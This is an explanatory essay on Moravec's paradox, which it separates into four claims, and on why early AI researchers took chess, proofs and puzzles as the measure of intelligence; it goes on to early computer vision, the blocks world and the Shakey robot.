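# Moravec's paradox and early definitions of human-level AI

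## What Moravec's paradox claims

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers matched adults at checkers, theorem proving and intelligence-test puzzles long before they could see or move about as well as a small child. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist who spent the 1970s trying to give a cart computer vision. The paradox often comes up in arguments about human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do what a typical or skilled human can do, because people disagree about which tasks that includes and which of them are hard.

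The usual source is a sentence in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to "adult-level performance in solving problems on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but "difficult or impossible" to get them to perceive and move about as well as a one-year-old. Many people leave out "in solving problems" when they repeat the claim, as Mitchell (2021) does in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Those words narrow the claim a little. Early programs did solve analogy puzzles from IQ tests, as *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) notes, but that is some way short of taking a whole test.

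In the book, Moravec uses the sentence to answer a suspicion he recalls from the early 1970s. Some creators of successful reasoning programs thought the poor results in robotics reflected the abilities of the people who went into it. Moravec called this "intellectual snobbery" and replied that, as demonstrations mounted up, it had become clear that the tasks themselves were harder. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints the passage. Moravec also had evidence of his own from the Stanford Cart. By 1980 it could get through an obstacle course, but it moved a metre at a time, with about 15 minutes of computing before each move, and took about five hours to cross a large room, as he recounts in *Robots That Rove* (1984).

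### A robot at the chessboard

Take a robot that plays chess against a person across a table. It must choose a move, see the board and move the piece.

Choosing a chess move suits symbolic AI, which represents a problem in explicit symbols and solves it by applying rules and searching through possibilities. A chess program records which piece is on each square. It uses the rules to work out the legal moves, then the legal replies to each, and so on for as many turns as time allows. It scores the resulting positions and picks the move with the best result against good replies. This works because chess is a closed domain, meaning that its rules, possible moves and measure of success are fully specified. Most of life is an open domain, which lacks such a specification. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec gives the example of a medical diagnosis program that may prescribe an antibiotic for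 a broken bicycle because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

The other two parts of the job call for sensorimotor skill, which is the use of the senses to guide movement, as in walking, grasping or catching. The robot's camera delivers an array of numbers rather than a list of pieces. Each number gives the brightness or colour of one point, and by Moravec's account a good picture has about a million of them. From this array, the robot has to find a bishop that is half hidden behind a queen and lit by a lamp, work out where it stands in space, and close a gripper on it without knocking over its neighbours. Mitchell describes most of the symbolic tradition as concerned with reasoning about input that has already been perceived. A chess program with a keyboard fits this description because a person looks at the board and moves the pieces for it.

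In 1991, computers were much better at choosing chess moves than at finding and moving the pieces. Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec then worked, had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but a person had to type in the moves. Moravec wrote that the best robotic system then available for locating and moving ordinary chessmen was "a complex and unreliable machine".

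### Four claims under one name

Writers use the term for different things. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses it for a rule about what is easy for people and for computers. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) emphasizes the computing power needed for tasks that people find easy, and includes socializing and recognizing emotions among them. Gurevich and Blass mention it in discussing a chatbot with no camera or arm. In April 2024 they told Google's Gemini that they were putting two animals of one kind and three of another into a closed space, and asked for the total. Gemini answered five, and gave the same total for a month later, without allowing for animals eating each other, dying or having young. A blog post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, suggests that Moravec probably meant something about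 computation, and that people now mostly use the term for something else.

There are at least four claims here, and they need different evidence.

The historical claim is that machines reached adult level at formal reasoning tasks before they reached a young child's level at perception and movement. For the chess robot, this means that skill at choosing moves came before a child's skill at seeing and handling the pieces. The early record is consistent with this. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) lists a checkers program that occasionally beat champions and a chess program that had won the 1977 Minnesota Open, while the visual inspection programs it lists could decide whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. To refute the historical claim, someone would have to find an early machine that could see and move around like a one-year-old before any program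 played checkers like an adult, which is very unlikely now. The claim predicts nothing about future robots, because it is only about the order of past events.

The computing claim is that perception and movement need far more computation than formal reasoning does. This was Moravec's main explanation from the start. In 1978 he wrote that computers were at least a hundred thousand times too slow for the functions that human nervous systems are specially wired for. On this view, a modest computer can choose a decent chess move but has far too little power to see the board or guide a hand. The claim would be refuted by a program that saw and handled the pieces as well as a child while using no more hardware than a competent chess program needs, or by a discovery that formal reasoning at an ordinary adult's level needs as much computation as seeing does. Such comparisons must hold the level of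 skill fixed, because beating a world champion takes far more computing than beating a casual player. Moravec based his estimates on the retina, so his evidence bears more directly on seeing the board than on moving the pieces.

The evolutionary explanation is that old skills are hard to copy because natural selection has refined them for longer. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than a hundred thousand years old. So the chess robot has to imitate two ancient skills and one recent one, and the recent one should be the easiest to build. A broad survey of skills that found no link between age and difficulty would count against this explanation, as would another cause that accounted for the whole pattern. One awkward case is steering towards light, which is older than eyes. Moravec built an electronic turtle that followed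 a light when he was still in high school, according to the introduction to his essay *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). A defender can answer that such a simple skill never needed much refining. That seems fair, but then age alone doesn't show how much refining a skill has had, and the explanation needs some independent way to tell.

The general rule is that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, stated half of it as "easy things are hard", a phrase Mitchell quotes. The psychologist Steven Pinker stated both halves in *The Language Instinct* (1994): "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He called this the main lesson of 35 years of AI research and predicted from it that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members were in danger of being replaced by machines, while gardeners, receptionists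 and cooks could feel secure for decades.

The chess robot fits the general rule in all three parts, but the rule also has to cover other tasks, including ones nobody has tried yet. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the obvious test, which is to rate a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plot the results. If the general rule holds, the plot should slope downward. Tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, and predicting stock prices, which is hard for both, count against it. The number of such cases depends on how one chooses the sample.

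Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the weaker claim that how hard people find a task "at best weakly correlates" with how hard it is for AI. Erdil's examples are multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, and outlining each cat in a photograph, which they couldn't do as well as people until the 2010s. If there were no correlation, Pinker's slogan would be false, but Erdil's claim would still be true. The paradox would also be much less useful for forecasting, because knowing that a task is hard for people would reveal little about how well machines will do it.

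### Holding one claim without another

The historical claim could be true even if the computing claim were false. If seeing took no more computation than chess, computers could still have succeeded at chess first because researchers worked on it first (the field's founders did prize it) or had not yet found the right idea for vision. Moravec reports that some AI practitioners held roughly this view, believing that the hardware was already sufficient and that unsolved conceptual problems were holding them back. He thought this could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

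That reply is about data and doesn't depend on how eyes evolved. Processing several pictures a second, at a million numbers each, takes a lot of arithmetic in any case. So someone can accept the computing claim and reject the evolutionary explanation. Someone can also accept the evolutionary explanation and reject the computing claim, because selection might have produced a way of seeing that takes little computation but is very hard for an engineer to work out. In that case the obstacle is design, and faster computers do little to remove it.

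Of the four claims, the general rule is the easiest to refute. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample to it but has no bearing on the historical claim or the computing claim. Narayanan, who calls the aphorism neither true nor useful, mainly targets the general rule and the evolutionary story people tell to support it. A reader could accept these objections and still think robots came late because vision needs so much computation.

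The chess robot is a slightly misleading example, though. Choosing a move is reasoning in a closed domain, while seeing the board and moving the piece involve perception and action in an open one, where somebody may bump the table, dim the lights or bring a set with odd-looking knights. The robot's difficulties therefore cannot show whether machines struggle with perception itself or with open domains of any kind. Narayanan favours the second explanation, arguing that symbolic reasoning works well only in closed and very narrow domains, and that reasoning elsewhere depends on common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. This view gets some support from Moravec himself, who in 1978 named seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning as the most disappointing areas.

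### Why "paradox" is a loose word

Strictly speaking, a paradox is a contradiction that follows from premises that all seem true. None of the four claims contradicts itself or the others. People had wrongly assumed that a task that is hard for a clever adult must be harder to mechanize than one a toddler does without trying. Moravec did not present the result as a puzzle either. The passage that Gurevich and Blass reprint immediately continues, "In hindsight, this dichotomy is not surprising".

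Much of the surprise comes from the word "hard", which can mean hard for people or hard for anything that attempts the task. Arithmetic can be very hard in the first sense without being hard in the second. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, a record for unaided work, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits during a trial of a few months. Moravec, who tells the story, concludes that people are not very good at rational thought in an absolute sense, and that "until recently we had no competition to show us up". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* contains the same argument about the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is superb by human standards but no match for a program that is not particularly difficult to write.

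### What Moravec expected

Moravec's 1988 sentence was narrower than Pinker's slogan. It compared adult-level performance on two kinds of reasoning task with a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec meant "difficult or impossible" as a description of the state of the art at the time, not a permanent verdict, since the computing claim implies that the difficulty should shrink as computers get faster. He spent much of his career estimating when it would disappear.

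Moravec's forecast changed over time. In 1978 he thought the technology could close the gap in ten years. In 1991 he estimated that hardware would need a little under fifty years to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence, and he treated the software as a separate problem. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

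Moravec did not expect reasoning to lead the way, either. His 1991 timetable begins with robots that have roughly a reptile's brainpower, around 2000 to 2010, then adds learning and the ability to simulate their surroundings, and reaches humanlike reasoning only in the 2030s. In 2000 he compared existing robot programs to muddy puddles that would deepen as computing power poured in, and doubted that reasoning programs would deepen in the same way. People often take the slogan to mean nearly the opposite, that machines will go on to master thinking and leave physical work to humans. Moravec's optimism about robots did lead him to one wrong forecast. In the preface to his 1998 book, ten years after *Mind Children*, he found that the earlier book's near-term projections had held up pretty well, with the big exception that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house.

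## Why the founders took chess, proofs and puzzles as the measure of intelligence

The founders of AI had practical reasons for starting with chess and proofs, and some of them gave those reasons before anyone had written a program. In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the mathematician Alan Turing considered building a whole artificial man, with cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands. He thought this was probably the sure way to get a thinking machine but far too slow and impractical, so he proposed building a brain more or less without a body. He then had to find tasks that such a brain could do.

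Turing listed games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics, and judged them by how little contact with the outside world they require. Games and cryptography ranked highest, and chess had the advantage of needing very little equipment. Translation and mathematics came slightly behind, and he advised sticking to branches of mathematics that make little use of diagrams. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive of these tasks because it is the most human, but he set it aside because it seemed to depend too much on the senses and movement to be feasible.

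Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed a test that separates mind from body. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing saw it as an advantage that the test draws a "fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He did not want to penalize a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. A machine may boast about its strength, but the interrogator cannot ask for a practical demonstration. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

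Turing's estimates suggest that he did not think the body was the simple part. He put the brain's storage capacity between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits and believed that only a very small fraction of it serves the higher types of thinking. He guessed that most of it holds visual impressions. He thought a machine might need no more than 10^9 digits to do well in his test, "at any rate against a blind man". These estimates come close to Moravec's computing claim nearly three decades earlier, though they concern memory rather than speed and Turing had no measurements to support them.

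"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) ends with two possible starting points for machine intelligence. Turing wrote that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. The other option was to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which was right and thought people should try both. Over the next fifteen years, artificial intelligence researchers mostly tried chess and similar tasks.

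### How a machine chooses a chess move

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made the fullest case for chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he called it an ideal problem to start with because its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor too difficult, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. He added that people generally believe good chess requires thinking, so a solution would force them either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". Only this last reason concerns intelligence. In a magazine article, *A Chess-Playing Machine*, he wrote that the problem was of no importance in itself, but he hoped the techniques would carry over to jobs such as routing telephone calls, translating languages and making logical deductions.

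Shannon's scheme assigns a number to each square of the chessboard. Zero means an empty square, 1 to 6 stand for White's pieces from pawn to king, and the same numbers with a minus sign stand for Black's. Sixty-four numbers, plus a few facts such as whose turn it is, describe the whole position, far fewer than the roughly one million numbers in a camera's picture of the same board.

The program then needs a way to score a position. Shannon offered a rough formula based on the maxims of good chess players. Its main terms are:

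score = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) + 0.1(M − M′)

The unprimed letters count White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns and available moves, and the primed letters count Black's. The full formula also subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and values the king at 200, so that no other advantage outweighs losing it. If White is a knight ahead and a pawn behind, with four more available moves than Black, the score is 3 − 1 + 0.4, or 2.4.

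The program has to look ahead as well as score positions, because a move that wins a queen may lose one on the next turn. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so the program scores nine positions. It assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so it values each of White's moves at the lowest score that can follow. Those values are +1, −7 and −6, and the program plays the move worth +1. To look further ahead, it works backwards from the final positions, taking the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White does.

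Chess is difficult for computers because there are too many possible positions to search them all. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves to about 10^120. Programmers therefore cut the search short or guide it with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. Many of the first AI programs were attempts to find good heuristics for particular puzzles.

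### Proofs, calculus and analogies

The best known of these programs was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the mid-1950s. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. The program worked backwards from each theorem, searching for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which to derive it.

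One early theorem in the book is that a statement that implies its own negation is false. One of the axioms is that if "p or p" is true, then p is true. Replacing p with "not p" gives "if not p or not p, then not p". The book defines "p implies not p" as "not p or not p", so the axiom becomes "if p implies not p, then not p", which is the theorem. When no such substitution worked, the program looked for another statement from which the theorem would follow and tried to prove that instead. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, and for one of them it found a new and better proof than the book's, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

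Newell, Shaw and Simon saw their work as psychology as well as engineering. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they sought a theory that would explain what processes people use to solve a problem and predict how well they do. In a paper on chess programs the same year, they wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

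Herbert Gelernter's program at IBM proved theorems of school geometry. It also worked backwards from the theorem, and it used a diagram to reject ideas that were plainly false in the figure. It received the diagram as a list of coordinates, so it didn't have to see anything. Its most famous proof shows that the two base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Schoolchildren usually learn to prove this by drawing a line from the top of the triangle to the base. The program instead compared the triangle with its mirror image, which has the same two equal sides and the same angle between them, so the base angles must match. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics, wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice this proof, but Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Pappus had apparently found it around the year 300.

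James Slagle's program solved integration problems from first-year calculus, in his judgement about as well as a good college freshman. Thomas Evans's program solved intelligence-test problems of the form "A is to B as C is to which figure?" Here too, a person looked at each figure and described it to the program as lines and curves. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, grouped these tasks with chess, checkers, theorem proving and planning assembly lines. In each case, he wrote, researchers took one well-defined, difficult task that requires intelligence and showed that a machine could perform it.

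The machines' performance varied widely. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion. A chess program at Los Alamos beat a beginner, but on a six-by-six board. By Dreyfus's account, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1960, Minsky admitted that the theorems machines were proving were "of rather undistinguished character". For these years, checkers supports the historical claim much better than chess does, because chess programs reached a respectable adult standard only in the 1970s.

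### From a chess program to a mind

Even so, Simon announced in 1957 that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would grow to match that of the human mind. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, a historian's account of these controversies, describes the habit behind such statements. Some researchers said "we're on the track of simulating thought" instead of "we have a chess program".

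Put into steps, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People need intelligence to play chess, prove theorems and do calculus.
2. Machines can play chess, prove theorems and do calculus.
3. So machines have the core of intelligence.
4. So the rest of intelligence will follow from more work of the same kind.

It is fair to say that people need intelligence for these tasks, and by 1965 it was at least partly true that machines could do them. But it does not follow that machines have the core of intelligence, because there may be ways to prove a theorem other than the way people do it. The conclusion requires an extra premise, that anything able to do these tasks must do them the way people do.

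The logician Hao Wang had already produced a counterexample, a program that proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in less than five minutes. It relied on results from mathematical logic instead of heuristics, which made it much better at the task but less like a person. Newell recalls that AI researchers defended the Logic Theorist by saying they wanted to find out how people would solve such problems. This defence is reasonable, but it means that success at the task is not enough and that a program must also succeed in a human way.

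Chess skill is a useful sign of intelligence in people because someone who plays well can almost certainly also follow a conversation, recognize a friend and cross a road. Human brains develop all of these abilities together, whereas a chess program can do none of the other things.

Newell and Simon tried to show that their programs solved problems the way people do. They compared the steps of a later program, the General Problem Solver, with a record of a person's reasoning on the same problem. In 1961 they reported enough agreement to call the program "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of "certain kinds of thinking". They also had another reason for optimism. By 1965, as Newell tells it, it had become clear that the main AI programs all used the same basic technique, search guided by heuristics. It was natural to suspect that a method that could handle logic, chess, calculus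 and puzzles was a general one.

The founders' best argument was probably that heuristic search worked on many different tasks, but those tasks were alike in an important way. Minsky wrote that he would usually assume a problem was well-defined, meaning that there is a systematic way to tell whether a proposed solution is acceptable. Logic, chess and calculus meet this condition, but comforting a friend and tidying a room do not. Heuristic search could therefore apply to every well-defined problem and still be of little use for most of what people do each day.

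Even if machines had the core of intelligence, they might still be far from having the rest. The rest might be the larger part, as Turing's guess about visual memory implies.

Shannon's other possibility, that people would narrow what they mean by thinking, seems to have come true for calculus. Slagle's program was a forerunner of MACSYMA, a practical system for manipulating mathematical expressions. Newell reports that MACSYMA's leaders presented it as "not part of AI".

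### Prejudice or convenience?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that, judging by the early projects, intelligence meant the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging. The founders proved theorems and played chess themselves, and they may well have judged a task's difficulty by how hard they found it. Seeing feels effortless, so introspection doesn't reveal the work involved. Newell provides some evidence from inside the field, writing that pattern-recognition tasks seemed "relatively trivial" to AI researchers compared with problem solving. This fits the snobbery towards robotics that Moravec complained about.

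However, researchers with no such prejudice could have chosen the same tasks. Chess and logic needed no camera and very little memory. Newell suggests that serious AI began as soon as computers had about four thousand words of main memory. One of Moravec's million-number pictures, at one number per word, would have needed almost 250 times that much. The results were also easy to score. Anyone could check that the Logic Theorist had proved 38 theorems out of 52, and nobody had a comparable score for making sense of a room.

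Brooks's remark can't settle the matter, because he inferred it from the list of projects, and choosing projects for convenience would have produced much the same list. A better test is a task that was easy to score but carried no prestige, such as reading printed letters. Researchers worked on this in the 1950s, so prestige can't have decided everything, but success at it didn't lead anyone to announce a thinking machine. Convenience seems to explain fairly well why the founders started with chess, but it doesn't explain why some of them later treated chess as a measure of intelligence. The charge of bias is harder to dismiss for that later step.

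### The people who worked on recognition

Only some early researchers ignored perception. In his history, Newell divides the researchers of 1955 to 1965 into two camps. One wrote symbolic programs and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. The other described its machines with continuous quantities, often took the nervous system as a model, and worked on recognizing letters, speech and images. Newell's typical example of this second camp's work is Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron (1958), a network that learned to classify patterns. This camp cared a great deal about learning, while the symbolic camp mostly built programs to perform a task.

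Through the early 1960s, researchers in pattern recognition and AI went to the same conferences. They then gradually moved into different university departments, with pattern recognition in electrical engineering and AI in computer science. At a 1971 meeting in London, the organizers of the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. Newell thought that by almost any account the two should have been a single field.

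Some people in AI still thought machines needed pattern recognition. Minsky made it one of his five main areas, alongside search, learning, planning and induction. A problem solver has too many methods to try them all, so it must recognize what kind of problem it faces. Most of his examples were visual, but he wanted recognition mainly to make search more efficient.

This split produced what Newell calls a "myth", the belief that higher reasoning was "relatively easy" to automate while abilities people share with other animals, such as recognition, were very hard. This is more or less Moravec's paradox, which Newell described in print five years before *Mind Children* and placed in a dispute he considered over by 1965. So at least some researchers already believed something like the paradox, and the founders' surprise can't have been universal.

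Newell calls it a myth that recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem solving "an add-on", but he doesn't say much about why it was a myth. He traces it to recognition programs doing things that looked shallow next to proofs and chess, which made recognition seem the harder problem. He also had a stake in the question, because problem solving was his life's work, and he warns the reader that he is a partisan in parts of this history. Still, he had a point about the word "easy", since in 1965 the evidence that machines could do higher reasoning consisted of elementary logic, school geometry, first-year calculus, checkers and some poor chess.

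### From power to generality

AI researchers had a similar worry about their own programs. A machine that could integrate functions could not do the supposedly trivial things that people call common sense. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, had called for work on common sense in 1959, but Newell says the field's interest really shifted in the mid-1960s, from power, meaning good performance on one hard task, to generality.

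Researchers began to use small artificial problems that they would earlier have thought too simple. A typical one was the monkey and bananas problem, based on tasks that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had set a chimpanzee called Sultan. Bananas hang out of reach, and the monkey has to work out that it can move a box underneath them and climb up. Solving the puzzle was no achievement in itself, but researchers wanted to use it to understand how anyone reasons about everyday things.

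This changed what counted as hard, since researchers now took a chimpanzee's problem as seriously as a logician's. But it left out perception, because the programs started from a symbolic description of the monkey, the box and the bananas. They never had to find a box in a picture or push one across a floor. By 1975 attention had shifted again to expert systems, which use large amounts of specialist knowledge in a field such as medicine. Work on powerful programs had also continued throughout. The successful chess programs of the mid-1970s examined about a million positions per move, which is very different from how a person plays.

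### Dreyfus's objection and Papert's reply

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the research institute where Newell and Shaw had worked on the Logic Theorist. He found that every branch of AI had started impressively and then met unexpected difficulties. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, for example. Over the next ten years, US government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, and he considered the result the field's clearest failure.

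Dreyfus blamed the assumption that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so that success with simple ones leads to success with the rest. He divided intelligent activities into four kinds.

| Kind of activity | Games | Recognition | Can a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Naming a country that starts with the last letter of the previous one | Fixed patterns, by reflex | Yes |
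| Everyday activity without explicit rules | Riddles | Varied and distorted patterns | No |
| Simple formal systems | Nim, checkers | A typed page | Yes |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go | Complex patterns in noise | Only to a small extent |

Dreyfus's example of a problem without explicit rules is betting on horses. A program can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do well with these. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program that checks every fact that could matter never finishes, and a program that leaves some out will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. Dreyfus thought that people keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention without having to list them.

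Dreyfus divided tasks by whether someone can state the rules and the relevant facts in advance. This division does not separate reasoning from perception, since he put riddles, which require no vision, out of a computer's reach but thought a computer could read a typed page. Nor does it separate hard tasks from easy ones. It is closer to Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains than to anything in Moravec.

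Papert (1968) replied from MIT with a furious memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, in which he denied that the field had stagnated. He wrote that Dreyfus relied mostly on early papers in anthologies and had no news of computer chess after a ten-year-old beat a program in 1960. While Dreyfus's paper was in press, a chess program beat Dreyfus himself. Papert also thought that outsiders mistook maturity for stagnation. He compared AI to aviation, where the first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, but the engineers of supersonic airliners worked on specialized problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone.

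Papert's more lasting objection was that Dreyfus asked only yes-or-no questions. Some computers play chess to some degree, and a sensible discussion has to say which computers and how well. Papert complained that Dreyfus never considered whether a task beyond the "puny machines" of the first decade might be possible for a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity. He also complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. Anyone who accepts the computing claim has to agree with Papert here, because on that view an early failure may mean only that the computer was too small.

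Papert was right about chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Dreyfus was also wrong that digital computers couldn't translate or recognize varied patterns. They now do both, but they learned to do so from huge numbers of examples, not from facts and rules that people wrote down. His argument against using explicit rules for these tasks has held up much better than his argument against digital computers.

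In 1967 Dreyfus extended his argument to robots, suggesting that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert answered that whether a particular arm can intercept a ball is a routine technical problem for engineers, and that philosophers had nothing to add. He regretted taking time away from what he called "the real problems of robotics".

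## What happened when programs were given cameras and arms

In the mid-1960s, AI researchers began connecting computers to cameras and mechanical arms. Programs for games, proofs and puzzles had worked almost at the first attempt, and Moravec (1984), in *Mobile Robots*, recalls that researchers saw robots as a richer medium for the same kind of reasoning. Some of the founders inferred that machines already had the core of intelligence. If so, a robot mostly needed a way to give a reasoning program facts about the room and to carry out the program's decisions.

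A few robots already existed. From about 1950 the British psychologist W. Grey Walter built electronic turtles that homed in on lights and turned away when something touched their shells. In the early 1960s the Johns Hopkins "Beast" wandered along corridors, looking for the black cover plates of wall outlets where it could plug itself in and recharge. At MIT, Henry Ernst connected an arm to a small computer and gave it touch sensors and crude light sensors. The arm could grope around a table and pick up whatever it bumped into, according to *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972). These machines relied on a few simple sensors, but researchers now wanted a robot that could look at a room and work out what was in it.

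### From numbers to objects

In Shannon's chess scheme, a 5 on a square always means a white queen, but a 90 in a camera's picture means only that one point is fairly dark. Suppose part of one row reads 200, 200, 200, 90, 90, 90. The drop could be the edge of a block, a corner where two faces of the same block meet, a shadow or a painted stripe. A grey block in front of a grey wall may produce no drop. Moving the lamp changes almost every number, even though the objects stay where they were. Size is ambiguous too, because a small block nearby can fill the same part of the picture as a large one further away.

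A good picture contains about a million numbers, and none is labeled with the object it belongs to, so the program needs some knowledge of the world to choose between possible explanations of the picture. Roberts (1963), in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, supplied that knowledge by assuming that the world contained only a few kinds of solid with flat faces. The work began as an MIT doctoral thesis, and the version people usually cite appeared in 1965.

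*Model-Driven Interpretation in Intelligent Vision Systems* (Mackworth, 1976) describes in detail two programs that Roberts wrote. The first looked for short stretches of edge in a photograph and joined them into a line drawing. The second tried to match the drawing using three models: a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism. It could stretch, turn and move each model, and join several to make a more complicated object.

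To find a suitable model, the program looked for features such as faces with three, four or six sides. It then matched corners of the model to corners in the drawing. The geometry is fairly simple:

H = RP

R is the stretching, turning and moving that makes the model into the object, P is the camera's projection of the object onto the picture, and H is the two combined. P was known from the camera, and the program could calculate H from four or more matched corners. It then calculated R = HP⁻¹. With more than four matches, it found the best fit and rejected the model if the remaining error was too large. This left the distance to the object unknown, so the program assumed the object was standing on the ground. After fitting a model to some of the lines, it deleted those lines and started again on the rest.

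### The summer of 1966

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set out a plan for summer workers in MIT's artificial intelligence group to build "a significant part of a visual system". The system would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and finally name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

The memo is dated 7 July. By the end of that month, the system was supposed to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that had plain faces and did not overlap, against a plain background. In August it would move on to objects like a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. Papert divided the work among about ten people. For example, one group would find regions of constant colour or texture, and another would work out whether their boundaries were straight or curved.

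The memo allowed only about two months to get from plain bricks to cups, but it didn't set out a plan to solve vision in one summer, although the story is sometimes told that way. That October, Leslie Lamport, one of the summer workers, wrote up some programs in *Summer Vision Programs* (1966). The programs start from a square array of numbers describing a scene. In a later note on the document, Lamport called it "of no technical interest". In 1968 Adolfo Guzman, whom Papert had put on object identification, finished SEE, a program that could divide a scene into separate solids once a person had given it a line drawing.

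### The blocks world

SEE belonged to a line of research on what people came to call the blocks world, a simplified scene of plain solids with flat faces. In Mackworth's account, the case for studying it was that blocks still cast shadows, hide one another and rest on one another, so a program has to deal with most of the problems of ordinary vision. Once researchers understood how to handle them, they could move on to "the fuzzy world of teddy bears".

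This sensible plan produced some elegant results. In 1971 David Huffman and Max Clowes independently worked out what the lines in a drawing of blocks can mean. A line may show an edge that sticks out, an edge that folds inwards, or an edge where one surface hides another. The last kind has two versions, depending on which side is in front, so each line has four possible labels. An L-shaped corner has two lines, which gives 4² = 16 combinations of labels, but only six of them can occur with real blocks. At a fork where three lines meet, only five of the 64 combinations can occur. A line must also have the same label at both ends, which rules out many more combinations. A program using these rules could reject some drawings of impossible objects that SEE had accepted.

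However, this reasoning starts from a drawing that somebody has already made. Such a drawing is much more like Shannon's chessboard than like a photograph, since every line in it is supposed to mean something. Roberts had separated finding lines from interpreting them, but Raphael reports that with typical noisy pictures this separation was neither possible nor particularly desirable. A program often needs a partial interpretation of the picture before it can tell which lines are there.

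Researchers also tested arms in the blocks world. They pointed a camera at bright cubes on a dark table and had the computer guide an arm to pick one up. Moravec notes that the computers were more powerful, and the programs larger, than those that had mastered chess, geometry and calculus problems. Even so, they could only "sometimes, with luck" find and grab a block.

Moravec's comparison supports the historical claim quite well, because a toddler can pick up a bright cube from a table. He exaggerates the other half of the comparison a little, since chess programs were still poor in 1965, but the geometry and calculus programs were reasonably good by then. The comparison is weaker evidence for the computing claim. The robot programs could have failed on a larger computer because it was still too small, or because nobody yet knew how to write such programs.

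### Shakey plans a route to a block

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed Shakey, a mobile robot, from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a box on wheels with a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors. A large computer controlled it by radio. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them.

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the ground rules that the team set in 1966. The team thought vision was probably one of the most important problems in designing such a machine, but decided against extensive research on it because they believed existing methods were "more than adequate" for an environment that would test their planning programs. They also called the engineering of limbs and delicate grasping irrelevant to the project.

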